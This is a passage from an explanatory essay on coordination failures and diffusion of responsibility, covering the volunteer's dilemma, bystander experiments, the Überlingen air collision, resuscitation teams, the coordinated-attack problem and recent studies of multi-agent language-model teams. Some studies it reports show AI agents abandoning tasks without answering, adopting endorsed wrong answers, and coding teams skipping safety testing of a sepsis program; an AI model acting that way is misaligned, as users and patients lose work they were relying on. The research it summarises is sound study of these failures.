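Copies that can watch each other over several turns have more information to help them coordinate. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. A pair failed if it broke the bridge or took too long. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of 50 games, and pairs of GPT-5.2 failed in 10%.

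Hayler and colleagues then told the models to avoid any plan in which the two players' roles could be swapped. This is sensible advice against arbitrary guesses, but every good plan for this bridge has such roles, and Grok's failures rose to 30%. Its average score shows that the bridge no longer collapsed, but the players now waited for each other to go first. The paper cites a 2024 video of two Waymo self-driving cars doing much the same at a narrow passage.

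In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed copies of a language model in rings of 3, 5 and 11. Each copy had to pick one of two colours and try not to match its neighbours, although at least one clash is unavoidable in a ring with an odd number of copies. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano kept switching together and ended with hardly fewer clashes than they started with, scoring 1–4% on a scale where 100% means the fewest possible clashes throughout. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 58–73%, largely because some copies decided to wait a turn before switching. A simple program that updated its colour with a probability of 30% each turn scored higher, at 75–83%.

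Agents that notice a coordination problem may still be unable to solve it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), some members of ten-agent groups correctly observed that the group was oscillating but could not decide what to do about it. In a small additional trial by Parsaee and colleagues, a copy of GPT-5.1 found a solution using the ID numbers of the nodes on the ring. It proposed that the node with the smallest number should switch while the others stayed as they were.

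## Why tasks go undone when anyone could do them

Anna and Ben gave up nothing by going into the water, but a second rescuer would ruin the rescue. By contrast, many jobs take effort, and a second helper wastes his own time but does no other harm. Broken glass on the sand, for example, may well still be there in the evening even though everybody wants it gone and any bather could clear it up alone in ten minutes.

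### The volunteer's dilemma

The standard model of such cases comes from the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). N players decide simultaneously whether to volunteer. If at least one does, every player gets a benefit b, but each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. Each player considers only his own gains and losses.

A bather who expects nobody else to clear the glass should do it himself, because b − c is better than nothing. If he expects someone else to do it, he should leave it and get b without giving up c. So there are N equilibria with exactly one volunteer, and each bather prefers those in which someone else volunteers.

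Players with nothing to tell them apart need a symmetric strategy, so suppose that each volunteers with probability p. Volunteering brings b − c for certain. Staying back brings b unless all the N − 1 others stay back too, so it is worth b − b(1 − p)^(N−1) on average. A player will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same, which requires

b(1 − p)^(N−1) = c.

The left side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else acts. Solving for 1 − p gives (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and all N players stay back with probability (1 − p)^N, which is

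(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table shows the results when clearing the glass costs a tenth of what it brings each player.

| Players | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Average number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 2.3 |

As the group grows, each player becomes so much less likely to act that the extra players do not make up for it. The chance that nobody acts keeps rising towards c/b, here 10%, but never exceeds it. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, connects this result with the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups are less likely to provide even a minimal amount of a collective good. Diekmann stresses how little the players gain from this equilibrium. Each averages b − c, exactly what he would get by always clearing the glass himself.

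Real people do not follow the formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once, in groups of between 3 and about 100. A higher cost made people less willing to volunteer in the smallest groups but not in larger ones, and willingness did not fall steadily as the groups grew. The formula therefore predicts a crowd's behavior poorly, and is more useful here for describing agents who reason perfectly and act differently only by chance.

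### The same problem without selfishness

Diekmann's players look like free riders, so it is tempting to think that better motives would get the glass cleared. Suppose instead that the bathers are common-interest agents. Let b now stand for the total benefit to everyone, and let each bather count everybody's effort as a cost. If they all volunteer with probability p, the expected value for the group is

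b(1 − (1 − p)^N) − cNp.

The first part is the benefit multiplied by the chance that somebody acts, and the second is the expected total cost of everyone's effort. Raising p increases the first part at a rate of bN(1 − p)^(N−1) and the second at a rate of cN. The best p makes these rates equal, so b(1 − p)^(N−1) = c, the same condition Diekmann's selfish players reached. An extra volunteer changes the outcome only when everybody else stays back, so well-meaning bathers have to weigh that chance against the cost of the effort, just as selfish ones do.

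With c/b at 0.1, ten common-interest bathers therefore leave the glass lying 7.7% of the time, and the group's expected value is about 0.70b. If one bather is assigned the job and does it, the value is 0.90b. Neglect accounts for about 0.08b of the 0.20b difference, and wasted effort accounts for about 0.13b, because on average 2.3 people fetch a bucket when one would do. Two bathers do better than ten, at 0.81b, and a bather alone on the beach also achieves 0.90b, because he knows that nobody else will do it.

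Good motives make neglect rarer when the benefit is spread over the group. Suppose each of ten bathers gains ten times what the job costs. A selfish bather compares the cost with his own gain, so c/b is 0.1, while a common-interest bather compares it with everyone's gain, so c/b is 0.01. If all ten are common-interest bathers, each volunteers 40% of the time and neglect falls from 7.7% to 0.6%, but an average of four people turn up. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* finds a similar limit among animals that share genes, where larger groups are less likely to produce a volunteer even when their members are close relatives.

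This happens even when everyone is certain about the glass, the cost and each other's motives, but it depends on everyone choosing once, without seeing what the others do. If the bathers can see that nobody has moved and choose again, they can avoid most of the loss, as with the ten rescuers who stepped forward before diving in. This is easy with broken glass, since anyone can see whether it is still there. It is harder when the job is to keep watch or check something, because someone who is not checking looks much like someone who has checked and found nothing wrong.

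### What human bystanders do

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure partway through the conversation. Of the students who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% when they thought one other student was listening and 31% when they thought there were four others. Darley and Latané called the cause "diffusion of responsibility", meaning that each listener feels less responsible because others could also act.

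Each condition had only 13 to 26 students. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, somebody helps 84% of the time, so the victim is almost exactly as likely to get help as he would be with one listener.

The seizure experiment is the bystander experiment most likely to apply to informed and well-motivated agents. The students could not see one another, so they were not copying other people's calm or worrying about being watched. They also could not tell whether someone had already gone for help, and an agent who knew all about seizures still wouldn't know that.

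Other causes are more particular to people. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, describe a common model in which a witness has to notice the event, realise that someone may need help, accept responsibility, judge whether they can help and then decide to act. A fully informed agent would not fail at the first two steps. An agent that cared only about the result would not be held back by embarrassment, which Ng and Clifton show could produce the bystander effect on its own.

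In one model, a witness thinks that each person present has some chance of disapproving if he steps in. If that chance is 12% and disapproval hurts twice as much as approval pleases, he steps in when there are up to three witnesses but not when there are four or more. He never considers whether somebody else will help. The model fits cases like offering a bus seat to a woman who may be pregnant, but it gives no reason to expect the same inaction from agents that do not mind disapproval.

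Much of the bystander effect in humans seems to come from doubt and embarrassment. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled 105 effects from studies with more than 7,700 participants. Other people's presence reduced helping by a modest third of a standard deviation or so, and by less when the emergency was dangerous. The usual explanation is that people recognise a dangerous situation as an emergency sooner. Ng and Clifton add that the effect can reverse when the danger is clear and the witnesses are competent to help.

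Outside the laboratory, Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. On average, nearly four of about 16 bystanders did so. Unlike Diekmann's players, these people could see one another and respond to what the others did. So having many possible helpers does not normally lead to neglect, although the recordings do not show whether four people were more than the job needed.

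Thomas Moriarty's beach experiment, published in 1975, is closest to Goodin's proposal. A researcher settled near a stranger on a New York beach, then walked away and left a radio on his blanket. Before leaving, he asked some strangers to watch his things and asked others only for something trivial. A second researcher then took the radio. Strangers who had agreed to watch the things tried to stop the theft 95% of the time, compared with only 20% for the others.

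The stranger had met the owner in both conditions, so he had much the same evidence in each that the man with the radio was a thief. The request settled whose job it was to intervene. It also gave the stranger a promise to keep and an excuse for confronting someone. Fearless, well-motivated agents would need the excuse less, but they could still use the knowledge that the owner had asked one particular person. Some of the large effect Moriarty found should therefore carry over to them, but his figures don't show how much.

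### Conformity in language models

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports a "bystander effect" in language models, but most of what it measured is a different effect. Each model had to follow a chain of three facts through a log to find an ID. Every prompt also contained a wrong answer. In some runs, the prompt named fictional auditors who would check the model's work, and whenever there were two or more, it stated that they had all agreed on the wrong answer.

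On one set of background texts, GPT-5.4 answered correctly in 100% of runs with no auditors, 97% with one who had endorsed nothing, and 23% with two who agreed on the wrong answer. Its accuracy then rose to 37% with five auditors, although five should dilute responsibility more than two. With two auditors, it adopted the wrong answer in 74% of runs, so the drop mostly reflects conformity in reasoning rather than a failure to take up a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy hardly changed on any of the texts.

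One result is closer to Darley and Latané's idea. On another set of texts, a single auditor cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%, but the model adopted the wrong answer in only 7% of runs. Shehata and Li describe its failures on these texts as disengagement, in which the model abandons the task without committing to an answer, so perhaps it did leave the work to the auditor. But in the other eight combinations of model and texts, one auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points.

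### AI agents that leave work undone

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of small, openly available language models play Diekmann's game itself for points over 200 rounds. Models whose developers had finished training them on preferences or rewards volunteered 46% of the time when the cost was an eighth of the benefit and 34% when it was seven-eighths. In Diekmann's equilibrium for three players, the rate would fall from 65% to 6%. The models responded to cost far less than the theory predicts, and because they were playing for their own points, the result is weak evidence about agents with a common goal.

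*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of 4 to 16 agents in a more realistic setting. Each agent had a different user's jobs to run, and the shared computing budget could not cover them all. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen (between one and two agents) with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% (four agents) with GPT-5.6-sol.

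The teams of Claude models needed someone to decide which jobs mattered most, but no agent had that task. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own, the teams did better at every size. However, the scenarios differed between team sizes, and the agents served users with competing interests. An inactive agent was also failing its own user, which is stranger than leaving a shared job to someone else.

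*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports a large experiment that found evidence against diffusion of responsibility. Six agents each handled one step of a supply chain and could raise an alarm about a defect. Some prompts told each agent that it had its own responsibility to flag problems and could not delegate it, while others described a responsibility that all the agents shared. Arslan had predicted that the shared wording would do more damage as the steps were split among more companies, but it did not. The experiment used two small models and varied the company boundaries but always had six agents, so it can't show what happens in larger teams.

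*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether well-meaning AI agents neglect a shared task. The researchers asked AI agents for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if the program missed it. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it could not do both. Either one agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same model. All the agents had the same goals.

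Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In the Mythos Preview transcripts, teams tested the finished program less often, noticed the missed patients less often, and tried less often to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, a single agent's programs scored 24 points higher than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, only 4 points of the advantage remained.

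Srinivasan and colleagues then compared two ways of assigning responsibility for the safety of the whole program. In the first, every coder was personally responsible and was told to fix any problem, no matter whose part it came from. This did not reliably help. In the second, the manager gave that job to one coder, and the programs scored 26 points higher on average than those of ordinary teams, though the improvement was uneven on two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to combine one responsible coder with a written statement of the safety requirements.

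This strongly supports Goodin's claim that a duty can work less well when everyone has it than when one agent does. But unlike bathers on a beach, each coder already had an assigned task, which was to write part of the program. The coders left the whole program unchecked partly because they kept to their own parts, so assignment had helped cause the neglect that a further assignment then reduced. The pattern was also weaker in a second task, a program for recommending news articles. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents did, by 3 to 17 percentage points, but differences in testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

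## How good actions interfere with one another

When ten bathers each fetch a bucket for the same broken glass, they duplicate effort, but the beach still gets cleaned. Interference is worse, because actions that would each be right alone do harm together.

### Three heaters in one room

Suppose a room is 4 degrees too cold. Three agents each have a heater and a perfect thermometer, and all of them want the room at the right temperature. Each adds 4 degrees, so the room ends up 8 degrees too hot, twice as far off as when they started. Each agent was right about the room and lacked only an assigned share of the 4 degrees to supply.

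An agent cannot solve this problem by guessing what the others will do. If each agent expects the other two to add 4 degrees, all three leave their heaters off and the room stays cold.

Checking the result and trying again can make the error worse. Suppose the agents can also cool the room, and each now tries to remove the whole 8 degrees. Together they remove 24, which leaves the room 16 degrees too cold. If N agents each correct a fraction k of the error, every round multiplies the error by 1 − Nk. The table shows the results for three agents.

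| Each agent corrects | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the error | −4 | +8 | −16 | +32 |
| Half of it | −4 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| A third of it | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of it | −4 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

The error shrinks as long as k is below 2/N, which is two-thirds for three agents. Agents who don't know how many of them there are can therefore choose a small k. If each agent corrects a tenth of the error each round, the error shrinks for any group of up to 19, but slowly. With three agents, the room would still be 0.7 degrees too cold after five rounds.

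### When everyone can do a share

If each of the three agents adds a third of the missing 4 degrees, the room reaches the right temperature at once without anyone assigning responsibilities, which limits Goodin's argument. Any three amounts that add up to 4 degrees would work, so there are infinitely many equilibria, but only one gives every agent the same amount. Identical agents who all follow the rule "divide the gap by the number of agents" will choose it.

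The agents do need common knowledge that there are three of them and that all three will take part. Mistakes about this do fairly little harm, though. If each believes there are two agents, each adds 2 degrees and the room ends up 2 degrees too hot, which is still better than 4 degrees too cold.

Many tasks do not divide like this. Suppose each heater has only an on switch and always adds 4 degrees. Then exactly one agent should press its switch, and the agents face the same problem as the bathers. They could take turns over several days, but they would still have to settle who goes first.

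Other tasks require each helper to prepare before starting. Suppose a job takes 30 minutes of work, and anyone who helps needs 10 minutes to prepare. One agent finishes in 40 minutes. Three agents sharing the work equally finish in 20, but their combined effort is 60 minutes. If speed is all that matters, everybody should help and no one needs an assignment. If the agents have other useful things to do, one of them should do the whole job, and they again have to settle which one.

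For AI agents, much of this overhead comes from passing on what they have learned. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses jobs whose steps must happen in order, and adds overhead for every handover, both for communicating and for the receiver to reconstruct what the sender knew. It cites an experiment with PlanCraft, a sequential planning test, in which every multi-agent arrangement scored 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

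Splitting up a long job can still improve results. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes two earlier results that seem to conflict. In one, a single agent did better than a team with the same reasoning budget, because summaries passed between agents lose information. In the other, a system completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. The paper treats the choice as a trade-off and uses the measured loss from a handover to calculate how long a job must be before splitting it works better.

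This extra work is weak evidence about fully informed agents, who would have no information to pass on. But some of the work each agent must do before it can help doesn't depend on knowledge. For example, three plumbers who know everything about a leak still each have to drive to the house.

A task can also be hard to divide because its parts must fit together. Two crews building a bridge from opposite banks may know that two heights for the deck are equally good, but the halves will meet only if both crews choose the same one. The same problem occurs in software when two changes each work alone but not when combined.

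*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested AI agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Parallelism reached about 2.2 on tasks that divided easily but stayed near 1 on tasks with steps in a fixed order. Searching files went well when each agent had its own file. Jobs that combined searching with writing were the hardest, because the agents had to avoid conflicting edits to one shared document. An agent could know that document perfectly and still not know which paragraph to leave to another agent.

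### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues an advisory to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The sequence below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

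| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alert: traffic | TCAS alert: traffic | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advisory: climb. Crew starts to descend | TCAS advisory: descend. Crew obeys within about two seconds | |
| 29 | Crew acknowledges the controller | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory: descend faster | |
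| 13 | | Crew reports its descent by radio | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS advisory: climb faster | | |

The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

Either plan would probably have worked if everyone had followed it. The TCAS plan was for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, while the controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level. The controller gave the instruction too late to keep the required distance throughout, but if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed 1,110 feet above the Tupolev. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended.

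Missing information was part of the cause. The controller was working alone at two workstations, and the telephone system had been out of order for most of the preceding minutes. He did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories. After repeating the instruction, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft. If he had known that the Boeing was descending, he would surely have told the Tupolev to climb.

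The Tupolev's crew, however, had both instructions and had to choose between them. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, explains that one airline had trained its crews to give priority to the controller and the other to TCAS. The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent, since it called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory.

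There was already a rule on priority. In a letter after the accident, ICAO (2002), the UN's civil aviation agency, quoted training objectives from 1997 under which pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. But the rule was not common knowledge among the people who needed it. So the accident involved both missing information and a missing assignment of authority, and fixing either would probably have prevented it.

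ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for following the advisory over the controller's instruction. The controller may not know about the advisory, and the advisories in two equipped aircraft complement each other, so a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the other aircraft. Full information would remove only the first reason, because two aircraft at the same height still have to move in different directions, and "you climb, I descend" may be no better than the reverse. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that the two systems coordinate their choices by exchanging messages over a data link. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice, so the address works like the names that let identical processors elect a leader.

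The rule is now much clearer. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre until acknowledging that the crew has resumed, or is resuming, its cleared route. The rule therefore makes one party responsible for acting and requires the other not to interfere, as appointing a lifeguard does.

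Writing down a priority does not guarantee that people will follow it. Learmount describes a near miss after the Überlingen collision in which a Boeing 767 pilot ignored an advisory to descend and climbed on a controller's instruction, while an Airbus followed its own advisory to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

### Who is flying the aircraft

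Two pilots can read the same instruments and want the same thing, but the instruments don't show which of them should be flying. Flying magazine reports the FAA's warning that misunderstandings about who is flying have caused accidents. Sometimes both pilots try to fly, and sometimes neither does. If both correct the same dip of the nose, their efforts can add up, like those of the three heaters, or they can work against each other on the controls.

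A turn requires a plane's hand and foot controls to move together. Two pilots could in theory divide these controls between them, but usually one flies at a time and both confirm any handover aloud. For example, an instructor tells the student, "You have the flight controls," the student replies that he has them, and the instructor confirms it.

After the first of these three steps, the instructor cannot be sure that the student heard. The student's reply removes that doubt, but the student cannot be sure that the instructor heard the reply until the instructor confirms it. The exchange gives both pilots only the first few of an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, but Regan thought these could be enough for co-operation.

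The Boeing's crew made such a handover a minute before the Überlingen collision. Before leaving his seat, the copilot gave the captain control, and the captain confirmed it a second later. When the advisory to descend came 25 seconds after that, the captain knew that responding was his job. Once back in his seat, the copilot urged him to descend harder, but the BFU does not report that the copilot took the controls.

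A verbal handover fails if the pilot giving up control does not let go. In *You have the flight controls*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, a flight examiner recalls a candidate whose hands and feet kept creeping back to the controls. She concludes that both pilots must always know who is *not* supposed to be in control. In these cases the problem is a missing or ignored assignment, which better information about the aircraft would not fix.

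### Organising a resuscitation team

Doctors treating a cardiac arrest also have to divide and coordinate their tasks. Somebody has to compress the chest, somebody has to prepare the defibrillator, and everyone must stand clear when it delivers a shock. Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2009), in *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, tested whether teams do this better if they have time to organise first.

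Researchers randomised 100 teams, each with three doctors and a nurse, and analysed 99. The patient was a talking mannequin that went into simulated cardiac arrest two minutes after the scene began. In half the teams, all three doctors were present from the start. In the others, one doctor was present from the start and the other two joined within 20 seconds of the arrest.

| First three minutes of the arrest | Together from the start | Formed during the arrest |
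|---|---|---|
| Time spent on compressions or shocks | 124 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Commands to colleagues | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Explicit assignments of a task | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Teams that were together from the start also gave the first shock after 67 seconds on average, compared with 107 seconds for the others.

Teams that formed during the arrest were 19 seconds slower to begin any suitable treatment, 40 seconds slower to give a shock and 53 seconds slower to give adrenaline. The late arrival of two doctors does not easily explain all of this, because it should have delayed each step by roughly the same amount. The growing gap suggests that these teams were still organising themselves.

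However, Hunziker and colleagues did not tell any team to allocate roles, and the teams differed in more than their organisation. Doctors who were present from the start had also heard the patient's history and examined him together. Missing information may therefore partly explain why the other teams did worse.

The figures don't show that explicit assignment in particular is the remedy either. When Hunziker and colleagues compared several possible predictors, each extra command was associated with 4.6 more seconds of treatment, but adding task assignment did not improve the prediction. Even the link with commands may be partly an artefact, because the researchers had told the nurse to act only when asked, so teams that gave more orders got more help from the nurse.

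In another simulation study, *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, participants said in debriefings that treatment went better when someone took the lead early and stated the roles aloud, and that a lack of early leadership caused confusion. These impressions do not measure how much faster treatment became. Three equally able doctors who knew everything about the patient would all know that the chest needed compressing, but they would still have to settle who would do it, since only one could do it at a time.

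## What communication can replace

Three doctors at a bedside can decide in about a second who will do chest compressions, because one of them can say "I'll do it." If communication is that quick and easy, a group may not need anyone to assign responsibilities.

### When messages are free and reliable

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) analyzes what ideal communication would do for a team of agents with common interests. Each agent sees part of the world, sends messages to the others and then acts. Sending messages carries no penalty, the messages arrive instantly and without errors, and all of this is common knowledge.

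In such a team, no communication policy can do better than having every member report everything they see. If a team switches to full reporting from another policy, such as keeping quiet, its members can still work out which messages the old policy would have produced and act on those alone. Full reporting therefore lets the team do at least as well as before, and often better.

Once all team members have reported everything, they have the same information. Pynadath and Tambe prove that the team then faces the same problem as a single agent that sees everything they see and controls all of them. Planning also becomes much easier. Finding the best plan without communication is NEXP-complete, which rules out any fast general method. With free communication, it is PSPACE-complete, like planning for one agent that sees only part of the world.

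A single agent that controlled every bather would still have to decide what each of them does. In the proof, one act of this imaginary agent is an assignment, a list with an entry for each member of the team, such as "Anna swims, Ben stays, Chloe phones". With free communication, a group doesn't need an outsider to assign the tasks, but it still has to assign them.

Pynadath and Tambe show that if every agent can already see the whole state of the world, communication makes no difference to how well the team does. This result is about the best joint policy, and it assumes that everybody will follow the same one. When "Anna goes" and "Ben goes" are equally good, whoever picks the policy has already broken the tie. Anna and Ben have no such agreed policy, so a shout would still help them even though they know everything about the water. Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in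 Multiagent Decision Processes*, models fully informed teams with one shared utility function, and he still discusses how they can coordinate their choices through imposed conventions or learning.

Messages, then, can help fully informed agents only by coordinating them. Ben already knows about the current, so he doesn't need a report on it. Anna's "I'll go" helps because it picks one of two equally good plans. Once Ben has heard it and stays on the sand, Anna has the task, much as if the town had appointed her, but only for this rescue.

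### The coordinated attack

Real messages sometimes get lost. In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced a famous example of the trouble this causes, which Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

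General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, and he knows B won't attack without it, so he cannot attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now B doesn't know whether A received the acknowledgement, and he knows A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A is in doubt again. Every further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, so the generals never attack, even if the messenger gets through every time.

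Halpern and Moses prove this by induction. If no message arrives, B has not heard of any plan, so zero messages are not enough. Suppose k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message will attack without knowing whether it has arrived. Because the generals attack only together, the other general must also attack whether or not it arrives. The last message is then unnecessary and k messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

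A guaranteed joint attack would require common knowledge of the attack, and each message that arrives adds at most one level of "he knows that I know". *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general result that when messages may fail to arrive, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without any messages.

The obvious reply is that sensible generals don't need certainty. Suppose a messenger has a 10% chance of capture on each trip, and B attacks if he hears of the plan. The table compares three arrangements.

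| Arrangement | Both attack | One attacks alone | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends one messenger and attacks regardless | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| A sends one messenger and attacks only if an acknowledgement arrives | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| A sends three messengers separately and attacks regardless | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

Waiting for an acknowledgement hardly reduces the risk of a lone attack and makes a joint attack less likely. Sending two extra messengers nearly eliminates that risk. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of shared knowledge that real systems can achieve, such as everyone learning a fact within a fixed time. Pilots handing over the controls aloud stop after three steps, and this nearly always works.

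The coordinated attack problem is a weak argument that fully informed agents need assignments, because generals who knew all the facts would both know whether the messenger had arrived. It is a better argument for making arrangements in advance. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the problem assumes the generals have no initial plan. If they had agreed to attack at dawn before separating, they would not have needed the messenger. Appointing a lifeguard has the same advantage, because everyone on the beach can learn of the appointment before anyone is drowning.

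### How conversations multiply

Two generals have one channel between them. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 possible channels and a hundred have 4,950. If one agent coordinated all the others, ten agents would need only 9 channels and a hundred would need 99.

With a shared noticeboard, agents don't need separate channels, but they still have to read the messages. If a hundred agents each post one message and read everybody else's, they read 9,900 messages between them. Most pairs won't need to talk, since two agents who edit unrelated files cannot interfere with each other's work. But they have to know that their files are unrelated, and the easiest way to ensure this is to assign them separate files at the start.

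*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) recommends roughly this for teams of AI agents that write software: before work starts, a planner gives each agent a separate part of the code and sets the order for merging the finished parts. The alternative is to warn agents when their edits clash, but the warning comes only after one of them has made the change, and these agents work in seconds.

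*CoCoBench* (2026) tests planning by teams of embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. Communication generally helped agents that decided separately, but it only partly made up for the lack of a central view. Larger teams seem to have more trouble, as average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, so some of the difficulty comes from weak models rather than the number of agents.

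### Two requests for the same code

In large software projects, many developers may each send an AI agent to change the same code. Each agent acts for its own developer, called its principal, and may not know about the other agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in a test called ParallACT.

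ParallACT has 155 pairs of requests. In 85 pairs, which Mediratta and colleagues call contradictory, both requests change the same code. Mechanically combining two good solutions fails for these pairs, although a single program can satisfy both requests. For example, one request asks for stricter rules about which variable names a program accepts, and the other asks for an option to accept names with dots. The remaining 70 pairs are complementary, which means the two changes have to fit together. In one of them, an agent writes code that identifies a network switch, and another writes code that uses this to label the switch's software.

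In the simplest condition, one agent gets both requests. In the parallel conditions, two agents get one request each and work at the same time on separate copies of the code. Some agents don't know the other exists, some know but cannot communicate, and some can exchange messages. In a further condition, each agent can send messages, also gets the other's request, and is told to solve both together. Agents can also take turns, and the second then starts from the code the first one left.

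Mediratta and colleagues try three ways of combining parallel work, and an attempt succeeds if any of them produces code that passes the tests for both requests. They also measure how many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are used relative to the single agent.

They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. They ran three openly available models on all 155, using two agent programs for each model. In the table, the numbers in brackets are Opus 4.8's costs, and the last two columns are averages over the open models.

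| Condition | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% | 72% |
| One agent delegates to two others | 58% (1.58) | 77% (1.18) | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one turn each | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents, two turns each | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) | 52% | 70% |
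| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% | 71% |

On contradictory pairs, Opus 4.8's success rate falls from 62% to 16% when two unaware agents do the work. Lack of skill does not explain the drop. When Mediratta and colleagues gave parallel agents the tests for their own requests, each agent's code passed its tests 98% of the time, but the combined code succeeded only 38% of the time. A single agent with all the tests succeeded 98% of the time.

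The ability to send messages barely helped, raising the number of successes from eight of 50 pairs (16%) to ten (20%). The best of four messaging arrangements reached 32%, at 2.23 times the single agent's cost. The agents mostly discussed the right part of the code, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read only about a fifth before starting to edit.

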